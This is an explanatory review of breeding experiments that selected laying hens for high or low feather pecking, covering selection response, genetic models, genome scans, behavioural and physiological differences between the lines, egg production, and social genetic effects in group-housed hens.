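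Aggressive pecking, the forceful pecks at the head that settle social rank, did not differ significantly between the lines in generation 2 or 3. *Long term selection for reduced or increased pecking behaviour in laying hens*, a review of four selection experiments, likewise concludes that aggressive pecking is unrelated to feather pecking. That conclusion now looks too general, because Iffland found that high-line hens in generation 15 gave 2.9 times as many aggressive pecks as low-line hens. She suggests that the association depends on hens still settling their ranks in a newly formed group. But the earlier Danish hens had also spent only a week or two together when the researchers filmed them, so the newness of the group cannot easily explain why the difference appeared only later. A weak genetic link between the two behaviours could have built up over many generations. Chance genetic changes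 could also have produced the difference, since the experiment has only one high line and one low line, both small.

### Why the high line changed more

Kjaer and colleagues calculated that pecking rose by about 1.0 bout an hour per generation in the high line and fell by only about 0.3 in the low line. One reason is that the low line was already close to zero. In generation 3 it averaged 0.63 bouts an hour, so even parents that never pecked would be only 0.63 below the average. With the heritability of about 0.2 that the researchers estimated, their offspring would average

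0.63 − 0.2 × 0.63 ≈ 0.50

which is a fall of 0.13 bouts an hour. The high line has no such limit, because some hens peck many times more than the average.

The other reason is that hens differ more from one another in a line that pecks more. In generation 3, the standard deviation was 39 bouts per three hours in the high line and 5.6 in the low line, according to figures in *Variance Components and Selection Response for Feather-Pecking Behavior in Laying Hens* (Su, Kjaer and Sørensen, 2005). If two lines have the same heritability and the breeder keeps the same proportion of birds from each, the line with larger differences has more extreme parents and so changes faster.

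Su and colleagues dealt with this by converting the counts to a scale on which large numbers are closer together. If y is the number of bouts in three hours, the converted score is

[(y + 1)^(−0.2) − 1] ÷ (−0.2)

Going from 0 to 1 bout adds 0.65 to the score, while going from 10 to 11 adds 0.05. On this scale, the estimated genetic change between generations 1 and 5 was nearly symmetrical, at −0.41 in the low line and +0.49 in the high line. The heritabilities were also similar, at 0.17 in the low line and 0.14 in the high line.

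Converted back into bouts, these changes take a typical low-line hen from about 1.1 to 0.35 bouts in three hours and a typical high-line hen from about 1.0 to 2.7. These numbers are lower than the line averages, which a few very active hens pull up. The low line's rate fell about threefold and the high line's rose by slightly less than that, so selection against pecking worked about as well as selection for it. Because the low line started from a low rate, however, its fall amounted to less than one bout in three hours.

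The figures of 1.0 and 0.3 have another weakness, because they include the founders. The researchers tested the founders at 68 weeks and later generations at 27 to 35 weeks. Su and colleagues left the founders out of their analysis because they considered pecking at the two ages only partly the same trait. The genetic correlation between pecking at the two ages is about 0.5, so many of the genes that make an old hen peck have little effect in a young one.

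### Lost cocks and a missing control line

The averages for generations 1 to 5, which Su and colleagues give per three hours, come to the following hourly rates.

| Generation | Low line, bouts per hour | High line, bouts per hour | High-line hens observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 3.03 | 225 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.38 | 219 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.63 | 133 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 2.01 | 273 |

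(The rates for generations 2 and 3 differ slightly from those of Kjaer and colleagues, who seem to have averaged over pens rather than hens.)

After the first round of selection, the low line pecked slightly more than the high line. This is not very surprising, because most of the available cocks became fathers and the researchers had chosen the parents by how they pecked in old age. The lines separated in generation 2, although both pecked more than in generation 1. Selection cannot have raised pecking in the low line, so the change in age or that year's conditions must have contributed.

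The high line's rate fell by almost two thirds between generations 3 and 4. Grams, Wellmann and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic parameters and signatures of selection in two divergent laying hen lines*, explain that the high-line males in generation 3 were accidentally killed and replaced with males from a control line. Kjaer and colleagues also mention replacement males from the control line, but place them in generation 1, after an error in handling the young cocks of both lines. These could be accounts of the same accident, but two separate accidents seem more likely because the low number of high-line hens in generation 4 suggests that something went wrong with breeding that year.

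Replacing all the males in one generation would erase about half of the line's genetic lead over the control population, because half of the next generation's genes would come from unselected birds. Yet Su and colleagues, who do not mention an accident, estimated that the high line's average breeding value rose smoothly through generation 4. If Grams and colleagues are right about what happened, that estimate is probably too high, perhaps because the pedigree did not identify the new fathers as unselected birds. This problem does not affect the estimate for the low line.

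Kjaer and colleagues compared the lines with each other, which is good evidence that selection made them differ but does not show how much of the difference came from the low line. To measure that, they would have needed unselected hens of the same age in the same pens. They acknowledged this when they wrote that "it is still to be shown if feather pecking can be reduced". Su and colleagues used the pedigree to separate genetic change from changes in conditions, a method that needs no control line but depends on the statistical model being correct. Their result makes a genetic decline in feather pecking in the low line likely. The raw averages are consistent with this, since the low line's average fell in each generation after the second while the high line's fluctuated.

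### Has the low line run out of variation?

After generation 5, the researchers sent hatching eggs to Hohenheim, where selection continued with somewhat different methods. Observers now watched the hens directly, in pens of 40 that held 20 from each line. They observed each hen for three hours in total, in 20-minute sessions over three days. Grams and colleagues analysed the records of 1,526 hens from generations 6 to 11.

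The first analysis used a linear model, the usual method. It treats a hen's score as the sum of her genetic value, an effect of her generation and a random remainder that follows the normal curve. The estimated heritability was 0.15 (standard error 0.07) in the high line and 0.01 (standard error 0.03) in the low line. If these estimates were accurate, the low line had almost no genetic variation left and its remaining pecking was due to the hens' surroundings or to chance, so further selection would be pointless.

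But so many low-line hens scored zero that no conversion of the counts could make them follow a normal curve. Grams and colleagues therefore also used a Poisson model, which is designed for counts of events. In this model each hen has an underlying rate of pecking, and the number of bouts that an observer sees varies around that rate by chance. Suppose one hen's rate is 0.1 bouts per three hours and another's is 0.5. The chance of seeing no bouts at all is

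e^(−0.1) ≈ 90% for the first hen and e^(−0.5) ≈ 61% for the second.

Both birds will most likely score zero, even though one pecks five times as often as the other. A breeder who watched them for 30 hours would expect to see about one bout from the less frequent pecker and five from the other, and could begin to tell them apart.

The Poisson model showed clear genetic variation in both lines. On its logarithmic scale, the genetic variance was 2.76 (standard error 0.24) in the high line and 1.43 (standard error 0.15) in the low line. A variance of 1.43 is a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a low-line hen one standard deviation above the genetic average would peck about 3.3 times as often as an average one (e^1.2 ≈ 3.3). The model also showed a small but continuing genetic decline in the low line, which the linear model did not show.

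If this is right, the low line is much like a flock in which broodiness has become too rare to select against. The hens still differ genetically, but three hours of observation reveal little of that difference. Iffland points out that breeders could distinguish more hens by watching for longer, though at greater cost.

The Poisson model probably overestimates the genetic variation. Hens can differ in pecking for lasting reasons that are not genetic, such as an experience in the rearing pen. The linear model's residual term can include such differences, but the Poisson model that Grams and colleagues used has no separate term for them, so its estimate of genetic variation may include some of them. It also could not account for differences between pens and observers, because that information was missing.

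Even so, genetic variation probably remained in the low line. Su and colleagues found that heritability was as high in the low line as in the high line over the first five generations. Grams and colleagues estimate that the number of parents was equivalent to an ideal population of 30 to 35 birds, which would lose only about 14% of its genetic variation by chance over ten generations. Selection also removes some variation, but it changes each gene slowly when many genes with small effects influence a trait. The difficulty of measuring rare pecking therefore explains a near-zero heritability in the low line better than a lack of genetic differences does.

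The Poisson model showed a small, continuing genetic rise in the high line too, but the line responded more slowly than it had at first. Grams and colleagues explain that they often could not breed from the hens with the highest breeding values, because these birds were difficult to handle and more of them died.

### The heaviest peckers

In the early generations, the standard deviation of pecking was two to three times the average in most groups. This happens when most hens peck little and some peck a great deal. Several researchers have asked whether the heaviest peckers are a distinct group or one end of a continuous range.

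*Analysis of severe feather pecking behavior in a high feather pecking selection* covers eight generations of the high line. The distribution of pecking looked like a mixture of two groups, and the change in the share of very heavy peckers over the generations suggested that a dominant version of a single gene had a large effect. The heaviest peckers also differed from other peckers in the activity of 456 of 14,077 genes, but this is weaker evidence because a hen's behaviour can itself alter her gene activity.

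A dominant version of a gene like this would be easy for breeders to remove, because the birds that carried it, or at least the hens, would tend to show its effect. *Genetic and neuro-epigenetic effects of divergent artificial selection for feather pecking behaviour* (de Haas, Pértille and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier research suggesting that two rounds of selection could eliminate it.

*The presence of extreme feather peckers in groups of laying hens* reports an analysis of seven generations of both lines and a cross between them. Extreme peckers made up only a very small share of the low line, but selection had not eliminated them. On farms, even a few such hens might start an outbreak of pecking in a large flock.

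Iffland, Wellmann and colleagues (2020), in *Genomewide Mapping of Selection Signatures and Genes for Extreme Feather Pecking*, looked for the same kind of group among 492 hens from generation 15. They fitted two overlapping distributions to the combined counts of pecking bouts from both lines. The first contained 63% of the hens, with an average of 2.3 bouts in seven hours of observation, and the second contained the other 37%, with an average of 13.8. By these estimates, the second group did nearly 80% of the pecking.

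Iffland and colleagues also estimated, from the shape of the fitted distributions, how often hens entered a period of pecking and how long each period lasted. Extreme peckers seemed to enter one about as often as other hens (1.9 times compared with 1.6), but they continued for about seven bouts each time, while other hens stopped after one or two. If so, heavy peckers differ from other hens more in what makes them stop than in what makes them start, and low-line hens might stop sooner rather than need more provocation to begin. But nobody observed these periods directly, and in an earlier cross between the lines the same method suggested that extreme peckers also started more than twice as often.

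The two groups may not be real either. Two curves will usually fit a long-tailed distribution better than one, even if the hens vary continuously. Very heavy peckers certainly exist, but the claim that they are a distinct genetic type would need support from gene mapping.

### Searching for the genes

If selection has favoured different versions of a gene in the two lines, the lines should differ strongly at that place in the genome. The usual measure is F_ST, which is 0 where both lines have the versions in the same proportions and 1 where each line has only one version, different from the other line's. Chance also makes small populations diverge, so Grams and colleagues simulated how much two populations with the lines' breeding history would have diverged by chance alone.

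Researchers tested 33,228 markers in 75 hens from generation 11. At 17 markers the lines had an F_ST of 1, which seemed unlikely to be due to chance, and 12 of these markers lay in clusters with other strongly differing markers. None of the 13 clusters, the most notable of which were on chromosomes 3 and 4, contained any of the genes that earlier studies had proposed for feather pecking.

Iffland and colleagues repeated the search four generations later with about six times as many hens, and found no marker that met the same standard. No significant markers remained when they combined F_ST with a test for unusually long stretches of unchanged DNA. The most different markers were scattered across the genome, as expected by chance. With only 75 hens, Grams and colleagues may have missed rare gene versions and so overestimated how completely the lines had separated. The extra generations also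 made complete separation by chance more likely. The earlier regions are therefore doubtful, although selection on many genes could have changed the lines without a detectable effect at any one gene.

A cross between the lines is a better test because it compares genes with the behaviour of individual hens. In *A genome-wide association study in a large F2-cross of laying hens* (2017), Lutz, Stratz and colleagues produced 960 F2 hens and tested the DNA of 817. They found four clusters of markers associated with feather pecking. Combining these results with those of Grams and colleagues raised the number to 13, but the additional clusters depend partly on the evidence that the later search weakened. Lutz and colleagues concluded that many genes with small effects control the behaviour, and that no single marker was useful for selection. They also found no support for *DRD4* and *DEAF1*, two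 genes that an earlier study had linked to feather pecking.

These results count against the dominant gene version with a large effect, which should have stood out in a cross of this size, provided that the 15 high-line birds that founded the cross carried it. Lutz and colleagues tested whether their nine strongest markers for feather pecking showed dominance, and none did.

The strongest remaining candidate is a region on chromosome 1. In generation 15, Iffland and colleagues found that markers there were associated with the number of pecking bouts and, more strongly, with belonging to the extreme group. The region contains three genes for parts of a receptor through which the signalling molecule GABA quietens activity in the brain. Iffland and colleagues propose that a fault in this receptor could weaken whatever normally stops a hen from pecking. That would fit their estimate that extreme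 peckers continue for longer once they start, but it is still a hypothesis, and the region contains 52 genes. It is also not among the places on chromosome 1 that Lutz and colleagues had identified.

### The lines today

In generation 15, high-line hens averaged 10.3 bouts in seven hours and low-line hens 1.51, or about 1.5 and 0.2 bouts an hour, according to Iffland. Both rates are about a third of those in generation 3, but they are not directly comparable because the researchers had changed how they observed the hens and now counted only severe pecking. The ratio between the lines is more informative, since these changes applied to both. It was about 7 in generation 3 and 6.8 in generation 15, so the relative difference had lasted twelve more generations without clearly widening. Iffland and colleagues attribute this to limits at both ends, since pecking cannot fall below zero and hens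 that peck extremely often are too harmful to keep in a group.

The University of Guelph in Canada also keeps descendants of the lines, alongside an unselected control line. In *Gentle versus severe feather pecking*, van Staaveren, Leishman and colleagues (2026) mixed hens from all three lines in 12 pens. For four weeks, they stressed the hens in half of the pens by repeatedly moving them in with strangers and by removing the perches and half of the litter. The stressed hens pecked severely about twice as often as the others (0.45 versus 0.23 pecks per hen in ten minutes), so a pen's pecking rate depends heavily on conditions even when its genetic mix stays the same. Because the researchers averaged the pecking over each pen, it is unclear whether stress made low-line hens peck more or mainly affected the high line. If low-line hens did peck more, that would suggest that selection had raised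 their threshold for pecking without removing the capacity.

Researchers selected another branch of the lines for seven generations, then kept the high and low lines apart but let the birds within each mate at random. Researchers could use this branch to test whether the difference in pecking lasts without continued selection, although chance genetic changes are a problem in small breeding populations. De Haas and colleagues studied its 18th generation at Wageningen in the Netherlands, using chicks bred from 40 hens and only five cocks in each line. They examined DNA from the brains of young birds and did not measure whether the difference in pecking had lasted.

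Selection on severe pecking has continued at Hohenheim. In *Hens and roosters of two distinct lines differ in immune cell profiles*, Hofmann, Stefanski and colleagues (2026) studied the immune systems of 180 birds from the 20th generation, half from each line. They also weighed the birds and found the high line heavier, as Kjaer and colleagues had in generation 3.

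## What else differs between high-pecking and low-pecking hens

Counts of feather pecking can't show whether low-line hens have lost the drive to peck or satisfy it in another way, such as by pecking at litter. Researchers have therefore also compared how the two lines forage, move and react to unfamiliar things, as well as their brains, immune systems and eggs. Researchers disagree about why hens peck feathers, and the interpretation of these comparisons depends on the answer.

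### Four accounts of feather pecking

The most widespread explanation for feather pecking, according to Lutz and colleagues, is redirected foraging. Hens naturally peck at the ground for food, and they are thought to turn to feathers when the ground offers too little of interest. *Effects of Dark Brooders on Behavior and Fearfulness in Layers* cites several studies in which birds that pecked the ground less pecked feathers more. *Early behavioral predictors of injurious pecking* also found less foraging among heavy peckers in commercial strains, but it mentions an earlier study in which the pullets that foraged most pecked most as adults. Falker-Gieske, Mott and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of the brain transcriptome in lines of laying hens*, write that later studies have not confirmed the redirected-foraging explanation.

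Another explanation is that hens peck feathers to eat them. Insoluble fibre seems to make hens feel full by keeping food in the upper gut for longer, and swallowed feathers may do the same. In *Effects of low crude protein and high-fiber diets on production performance*, hens had better plumage when their feed contained extra fibre from oat hulls. This result is consistent with feather eating, but also with redirected foraging, because a hen that feels full may forage less.

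The remaining explanations concern temperament. One is that fearful hens are more likely to become peckers. The other is that heavy peckers are hyperactive, and pecking is one of many things they do too much.

| Account | What to expect of low-line hens |
|---|---|
| Redirected foraging | They forage less, or they forage normally but keep to the ground |
| Feather eating | They eat fewer loose feathers |
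| Fearfulness | They are less fearful |
| General hyperactivity | They move about less, even when no pecking is involved |

The first account is hard to refute because it allows two outcomes. But which outcome occurs matters for welfare, because a hen that forages normally still needs something to forage in.

*Pecking Behavior in Conventional Layer Hybrids and Dual-Purpose Hens* reports that van der Eijk and her colleagues found that adult high-line hens gave severe pecks more often than low-line and unselected hens. The lines did not differ in gentle pecking, so low-line hens have evidently not lost all interest in other birds' feathers. Gentle pecking may come from social exploration and severe pecking from ground pecking, as van der Eijk (2019) explains in *Gut microbiota and feather pecking*.

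### Differences that arise by chance

Genetic drift is chance variation in which gene versions parents pass on. It is strongest when there are few parents, and it can make two lines differ in any heritable trait, including traits that have nothing to do with pecking. If F is the share of its genetic variation that each line has lost to drift, the chance difference between the lines' averages has a standard deviation of

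√(4F) × σ_A

where σ_A is the standard deviation of the hens' additive genetic values. For a loss of 14% over ten generations, the estimate given earlier, this is about 0.75σ_A. If the trait has a heritability of 0.3, σ_A is about 0.55 of the total standard deviation among hens, so the lines would typically differ by

0.75 × 0.55 ≈ 0.4 standard deviations.

If researchers compared 60 hens from each line on many such traits, none of them related to pecking, about 40% of the traits would show a statistically significant difference. The differences would be real, but selection would not be the reason for them. Lutz (2016), in *Genetic Analyses of Feather Pecking and related Behavior Traits of Laying Hens*, reports an average F_ST of 0.15 between the lines in generation 10, which is roughly what drift alone would produce.

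Testing more hens from the same lines doesn't solve this problem. The flocks at Hohenheim, Wageningen and Guelph all descend from one Danish high line and one Danish low line, so a result found in all three may come from genetic drift that happened once, in the 1990s.

An unselected control line helps somewhat. If selection on pecking also changed activity, for example, the control hens should fall between the other two lines in activity. But drift alone would produce the order high, control, low one time in six if all three lines drifted equally, and one time in four if the control line barely drifted.

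Crossing the lines is a better check. In the F2 generation, genes for pecking and genes for unrelated traits are no longer associated, except where they lie close together on a chromosome. Researchers can also compare peckers with non-peckers from the same line. The 13 heavy peckers chosen for *Cecal motility and the impact of Lactobacillus in feather pecking laying hens* included four unselected hens, so there are enough of both for this comparison.

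### Foraging and feather eating

In *Selection on feather pecking affects response to novelty and foraging behaviour*, De Haas, Nielsen and colleagues (2010) tested 16 hens from each line in a four-armed maze. The hens were 35 weeks old and came from the tenth generation. After three training sessions, each hen had ten minutes to choose between ordinary feed pellets, feathers, grass, and mealworms hidden in wood shavings.

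Both lines preferred the worms, and neither showed a clear preference for feathers. The high-line hens had more bouts of worm eating and ate faster. De Haas and colleagues concluded that high-line hens are more motivated to peck in general.

Low-line hens will therefore still search through litter for food they like. The experiment had no control line, so it is unclear whether they forage as much as unselected hens. If the high line was unusually keen and the low line normal, selection may not have changed the low line's foraging. The experiment was also a weak test of feather eating, since a hen may like feathers but prefer worms.

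Lutz had a larger sample, with records of feather eating, activity and pecking for 897 hens from the F2 cross between the lines. She tested feather eating in individual cages when the hens were about 19 weeks old, and estimated its heritability at 0.36. Its genetic correlation with feather pecking was only 0.17, so genetic differences in feather eating would account for about 3% (0.17 squared) of the genetic variation in pecking.

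Lutz also fitted a model in which feather eating and activity each influence pecking. The estimated effect of feather eating was positive (0.258), while that of activity was close to zero (0.046). But the model assumes that eating feathers leads to pecking and does not test whether pecking leads to eating. Feather eating may well be part of why some hens peck, but it doesn't seem to be the main trait that selection changed.

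### Activity

The lines differ more consistently in how much they move. A Danish experiment used transponders to track 325 pullets from the high, low and control lines after six generations of selection. The pullets were reared in mixed groups, and antennas in the litter recorded them from 13 to 17 weeks of age. High-line pullets averaged 0.72 records an hour, control pullets 0.62 and low-line pullets 0.57. A second experiment tracked 40 chicks during the day at five weeks of age. High-line chicks walked 122 metres an hour and low-line chicks 99.

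The transponder experiment, unlike most comparisons between the lines, directly shows a change in the low line. Low-line pullets were about 8% less active than the controls, a statistically significant difference. The high line was the most active of the three, as the hyperactivity account predicts. But it was only about a quarter more active than the low line, while in generation 5 it pecked feathers about five times as often. General hyperactivity is unlikely to produce so large a difference in feather pecking.

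The F2 cross also provides evidence against a close link between pecking and activity. Lutz found a genetic correlation of 0.04 between them, which suggests that mostly different genes affect the two and that drift may have caused some of the difference in activity. But genetic correlations from this cross are imprecise. Those between pecking and fear had standard errors above 0.3, and if the standard error here is similar, a moderate correlation is still possible.

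Hyperactive people often have difficulty holding back an action. Researchers tested this ability in hens from a flock of 84 high-line and 48 unselected birds, using a Go/No-Go task, in which the animal has to respond to one signal and refrain from responding to another. The paper's title gives the main result, *Chickens selected for feather pecking can inhibit prepotent motor responses*, where "prepotent" means the response that the animal is readiest to make. So an inability to hold back actions apparently doesn't explain why high-line hens are more active than other hens.

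### Fear and stress

Most results suggest that low-line hens are more fearful than high-line hens, the opposite of what we would expect if fear made hens peck. In the maze, before any training, low-line hens walked less, took longer to call and made fewer exploratory pecks than high-line hens. They also moved their wings more and defecated more.

Van der Eijk, Lammers and colleagues, in *Feather pecking genotype and phenotype affect behavioural responses of laying hens*, added an unselected control line and used four standard tests. They gave the birds an unfamiliar object, put them in an unfamiliar place, released them in an open arena, and measured tonic immobility, the motionless state a chicken enters when someone turns it on its back. The high-pecking line repeatedly responded more actively than both the low-pecking line and the controls, as young birds and as adults. Selection for more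 pecking may therefore have changed these responses more than selection against it did.

These tests are hard to interpret mainly because they infer fear largely from movement. A hen that quickly crosses an open arena scores as unafraid, but she may simply be active. The droppings in the maze are better evidence because they don't depend on how far a hen walks, and they suggest that the low-line hens really were more frightened. The difference doesn't always appear, however. Van der Eijk cites a 2010 study that found no difference in fear between adult hens of the two lines, and a 2017 study in which high-line chicks were less fearful but adolescents were not.

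In commercial hens, by contrast, pecking is usually associated with more fear. *Association with Different Housing and Welfare Parameters* found that fewer hens approached an unfamiliar object in flocks with slight feather damage or severe cannibalism. Fear could lead to pecking, but being pecked could also make hens fearful. Van der Eijk and colleagues found that hens that received severe pecks responded more passively than those that did not, which gives some support to the second explanation.

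Within the high line, the peckers also responded more actively than the other hens. Genetic drift between the lines can't explain this difference, so it is some of the best evidence that an active temperament and feather pecking go together. However, being pecked may have made the other hens passive.

The F2 cross adds little evidence of a genetic link between pecking and fear. The largest genetic correlation between pecking and any of the fear tests was 0.27, for tonic immobility in chicks, with a standard error of 0.35. Its direction is also uncertain, because the scoring Lutz describes doesn't match the averages she gives. If the correlation were real, breeding from the best half of the birds on this test would reduce pecking about a quarter as fast as selecting on pecking itself.

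Results for stress hormones are also inconsistent. Some earlier work found that when stressed, high-line birds released more corticosterone, the main stress hormone in chickens. In *High and low feather pecking selection lines of laying hens*, Pichová, Košťál and colleagues (2021) found no significant difference in corticosterone between the lines.

### Serotonin and dopamine

Serotonin, which carries signals between brain cells, plays some part in feather pecking, since drugs that interfere with its reuptake reduce the behaviour, as de Haas and colleagues noted in 2024. In the 2017 study, serotonin activity in several brain regions was lower in high-line chicks than in low-line chicks, but by adulthood the difference had disappeared or reversed. Van der Eijk suggests that pecking, or being pecked, may cause this shift. If so, measurements in chicks are a better guide than those in adults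 to what selection changed.

*Feather pecking and monoamines* reports that adult severe peckers released more serotonin at baseline in part of the forebrain. A drug that makes brain cells release serotonin had similar effects in both lines, so the peckers did not simply have more serotonin stored.

The evidence on dopamine is weaker. In *Variation in neighbouring genes of the dopaminergic and serotonergic systems*, Flisikowski, Schwarzenbacher and colleagues examined the dopamine receptor gene *DRD4* because researchers had linked it to exploration in several other species. They reported that variation in this part of the genome affects feather pecking, but the F2 cross did not support a role for *DRD4*.

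### Genes, immunity and gut bacteria

Falker-Gieske and colleagues measured gene activity in the brains of 48 hens, in 24 pairs of full sisters from the two lines. They compared hens before and after a light stimulus, because bright light can provoke pecking. If low-line hens peck less because their brains react less to such a trigger, the light should have changed their gene activity less than it changed that of high-line hens.

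The light altered the activity of 28 genes, but the researchers found no difference between the high-pecking and low-pecking lines in how those genes responded. Several of the genes belong to the body's daily clock, so the hens' brains may have been reacting to the light as a sign of morning, which has little to do with pecking. With only 48 hens, the study could also have missed a modest difference between the lines.

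Between the lines themselves, 423 of 13,070 active genes differed in their activity. The function of 305 is uncertain. Many of the others affect the immune system or signalling between brain cells, especially signalling by acetylcholine. Falker-Gieske and colleagues propose that gut bacteria influence the immune system, which then alters acetylcholine signalling and eventually serotonin and dopamine. Their experiment did not test this sequence. Drift also changes gene activity, as it does any other heritable trait, and without a control line the experiment could not separate the effects of drift from those of selection.

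The results also overlapped little with those of earlier studies, which had used different methods and, in one case, much older birds. One gene that did recur was *MAOA*, which codes for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and dopamine.

De Haas and colleagues used DNA to try to separate selection from drift in the randomly mated branch of the lines. They sampled the thalamus, a relay area in the brain, in ten eight-week-old pullets per line. They also measured methylation, chemical tags on DNA that help control gene activity. After quality checks, they compared DNA sequences at 76,414 markers in 16 birds. They classed a marker as positively selected if its F_ST was above 0.25 and Tajima's D, a measure of the diversity around it, was negative.

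The first criterion is not strict enough for such small lines. Five cocks and 40 hens per line are equivalent to an ideal population of

4 × 5 × 40 ÷ 45 ≈ 18 birds

which loses about 2.8% of its variation in each generation. If the earlier generations were equally small, each line would have lost about 27% in the 11 generations of random mating, and many markers could exceed an F_ST of 0.25 by chance. The study is more useful for finding candidate genes than for showing which differences selection caused. Methylation is harder still to interpret, because a bird's experiences can alter it as well as its genes.

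In the 2026 study of 180 birds, Hofmann and colleagues counted immune cells in the blood, spleen and caecal tonsils (immune tissue in the gut). High-line birds of both sexes had smaller spleens than low-line birds. High-line hens, but not cocks, also had fewer CD4+ cells in the caecal tonsils. These cells include the helper T cells that coordinate immune responses.

Hofmann and colleagues think this supports the idea that an immune imbalance in the gut contributes to pecking. The imbalance could also result from pecking, because swallowed feathers alter the gut's bacteria. The researchers examined many cell types in three tissues and had no control line, so chance and genetic drift are both serious possibilities. They have yet to show that the difference in CD4+ cells recurs in other lines.

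In an earlier study, high-line birds also had fewer *Lactobacillus* bacteria in their droppings than low-line birds. Van der Eijk tested whether gut bacteria affect behaviour by giving newly hatched chicks bacteria from one line or the other. Wageningen University & Research reported that chicks of either line responded more actively after receiving bacteria from their own line than after receiving the other line's or none. Van der Eijk had expected the chicks to behave like the donors. Gut bacteria can evidently affect how a chick behaves, but the experiment does not support the idea that they explain the difference between the lines.

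### Eggs, feed and plumage

Farmers would have little use for a low-pecking line that laid badly. Su, Kjaer and Sørensen (2006), in *Divergent selection on feather pecking behavior in laying hens has caused differences*, recorded four weeks of laying by generation 5 hens aged about 40 weeks.

| Measure | Low line | High line |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs in four weeks | 24.4 | 18.3 |
| Total egg mass | 1,223 g | 1,132 g |
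| Average egg weight | 59.2 g | 60.7 g |
| Height of the white (Haugh units) | 64.9 | 73.0 |
| Shell thickness | 0.370 mm | 0.381 mm |
| Yolk as a share of the egg | 29.5% | 30.6% |
| Plumage score | 16.9 | 11.6 |

The low line laid more eggs, while the high line's eggs were slightly larger, with firmer whites and thicker shells. One of the low line's figures looks wrong, because 24.4 eggs of 59.2 g would weigh about 1,444 g, but the total egg mass suggests a number nearer 21. The low line's advantage in egg mass, about 8%, is probably more reliable than its advantage in egg number.

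The control line was intermediate in these egg traits, as expected if selection caused the differences. However, Lutz cites a positive genetic correlation between pecking and egg production in the F2 cross, and warns that breeding against pecking could slow progress in egg laying. If that correlation is right, the low line laid better because of genetic drift or because its hens lived with flockmates that did them less harm, and another low-pecking line might not lay as well.

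Low-line hens also needed less feed to maintain their bodies. They ate 32.6 g a day per unit of metabolic body weight, a measure that allows for larger animals needing less energy per kilogram, compared with 38.0 g in the control line and 43.4 g in the high line. Differences in plumage accounted for 60% of the gap between the high and low lines, because a hen with bare patches loses more heat. Any flock that keeps its feathers should therefore eat less, whether or not pecking and metabolism are genetically linked. Greater activity in the high line may account for some of the rest of the gap.

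### Does a pecker stay a pecker?

If pecking were a fixed trait of certain hens, the same birds should peck at every age. In *Individual Consistency of Feather Pecking Behavior in Laying Hens* (2015), Daigle, Rodenburg and colleagues followed 300 hens of the commercial White Shaver strain, kept in pens of ten. They filmed the hens for an hour at each of five ages between 21 and 37 weeks, and sorted them by whether they gave severe pecks, received them, did both or did neither.

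Over the whole period, 5% of hens were consistent peckers, 29.4% consistently both gave and received pecks, 7.9% were consistent victims and 3.9% consistently did neither. The remaining 53.8% changed category. These figures probably understate how consistent hens are as peckers, because a hen that pecks at every age changes category when another bird starts to peck her, and because an hour of film can easily miss a hen that pecks only occasionally.

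At each age, between 48% and 73% of the hens gave severe pecks, so most hens in this strain can peck severely, but only a minority do so very persistently. Daigle and colleagues found no differences in corticosterone or blood serotonin between the categories.

The F2 hens were more consistent over a shorter time. In Lutz's analysis of three consecutive days, lasting differences between hens accounted for 56% of the variation in daily pecking on the model's scale, but additive genetic differences accounted for only 19%. Much of the lasting difference between hens was therefore not additive genetic. Lutz suggests that hens that have pecked once may keep pecking. If so, some low-line hens may peck little only because nothing has triggered their first peck.

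In the Guelph experiment by van Staaveren and colleagues on 394 hens from all three lines, stress doubled severe pecking but had no significant overall effect on gentle pecking. By the end, 88% of the stressed hens had severe feather damage, compared with 74% of the others. Severe pecking thus responds to both selection and stress, apparently much more than gentle pecking does.

### What low-line hens still do

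Low-line hens still forage for hidden food, explore unfamiliar places and peck gently at other birds. They explore less actively than high-line hens and walk slightly less than unselected ones. Their foraging is probably close to normal, but that conclusion rests on 16 hens in one maze, with no unselected birds for comparison. None of these experiments measured dustbathing, so there is no good evidence on whether selection has changed it.

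This makes it unlikely that selection removed a broad motivation such as foraging or exploration. A higher threshold for severe pecking explains the results better, perhaps together with a somewhat weaker urge to peck at things in general. Low-line hens may instead have the same urge but direct it at the litter, which would be a good outcome in a floor pen but a poor one in a bare cage. To find out, researchers would have to count pecks at the ground and at objects in all three lines, with and without litter, and measure how hard the hens will work to reach litter.

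Existing video of the hens at Guelph may help show whether low-line hens peck more under stress. The hens wore backpacks that identified each bird, so researchers could still count each line's severe pecks separately. If the low-line hens did peck more, farmers who keep such hens will still need to provide litter and avoid stressing them.

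## Selecting whole cages of hens for survival

To choose parents by their feather pecking, the Danish and German researchers had to film or watch each hen for hours. A breeding company that tests tens of thousands of hens can't do this, but it can record which hens die. Among hens with intact beaks, many deaths are due to cannibalism. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* cites mortality of 22 to 37% in crossbred hens with intact beaks, compared with 2 to 3% in beak-trimmed hens of the same crosses.

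However, selecting on survival counts against a hen that her cagemates peck to death and may favour the hen that killed her.

### A hen's record depends on her cagemates

In the 1960s the geneticist Bruce Griffing worked out what selection does when animals affect one another's performance. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain his model. In a cage of n hens, the record of hen i is

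Pᵢ = Dᵢ + ΣSⱼ

where Dᵢ is her direct effect on her own record, Sⱼ is the social effect of cagemate j, and the sum covers her n − 1 cagemates. Each effect is partly genetic and partly due to circumstances. For survival in a flock with cannibalism, D reflects how well a hen avoids becoming a victim, and S reflects how much she harms others. Her genes affect her own record once and other hens' records n − 1 times, so her total breeding value is

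T = A_D + (n − 1)A_S

where A_D and A_S are the genetic parts of her direct and social effects.

Suppose there are two kinds of hen in cages of four. A mild hen lays 250 eggs a year and has no effect on her cagemates. A bully lays 270 but reduces each cagemate's yearly total by 15.

| Cage | Eggs per bully | Eggs per mild hen | Cage total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mild hens | – | 250 | 1,000 |
| One bully, three mild hens | 270 | 235 | 975 |
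| Two bullies, two mild hens | 255 | 220 | 950 |
| Four bullies | 225 | – | 900 |

In a mixed cage, a bully always lays 35 more eggs than a mild hen, so a breeder who picks the best layer picks a bully. If daughters take after their mothers, the flock gradually fills with bullies and the cage total falls towards 900. Ranking by total breeding value correctly puts the mild hen first, with 250 against 270 − 3 × 15 = 225 for a bully.

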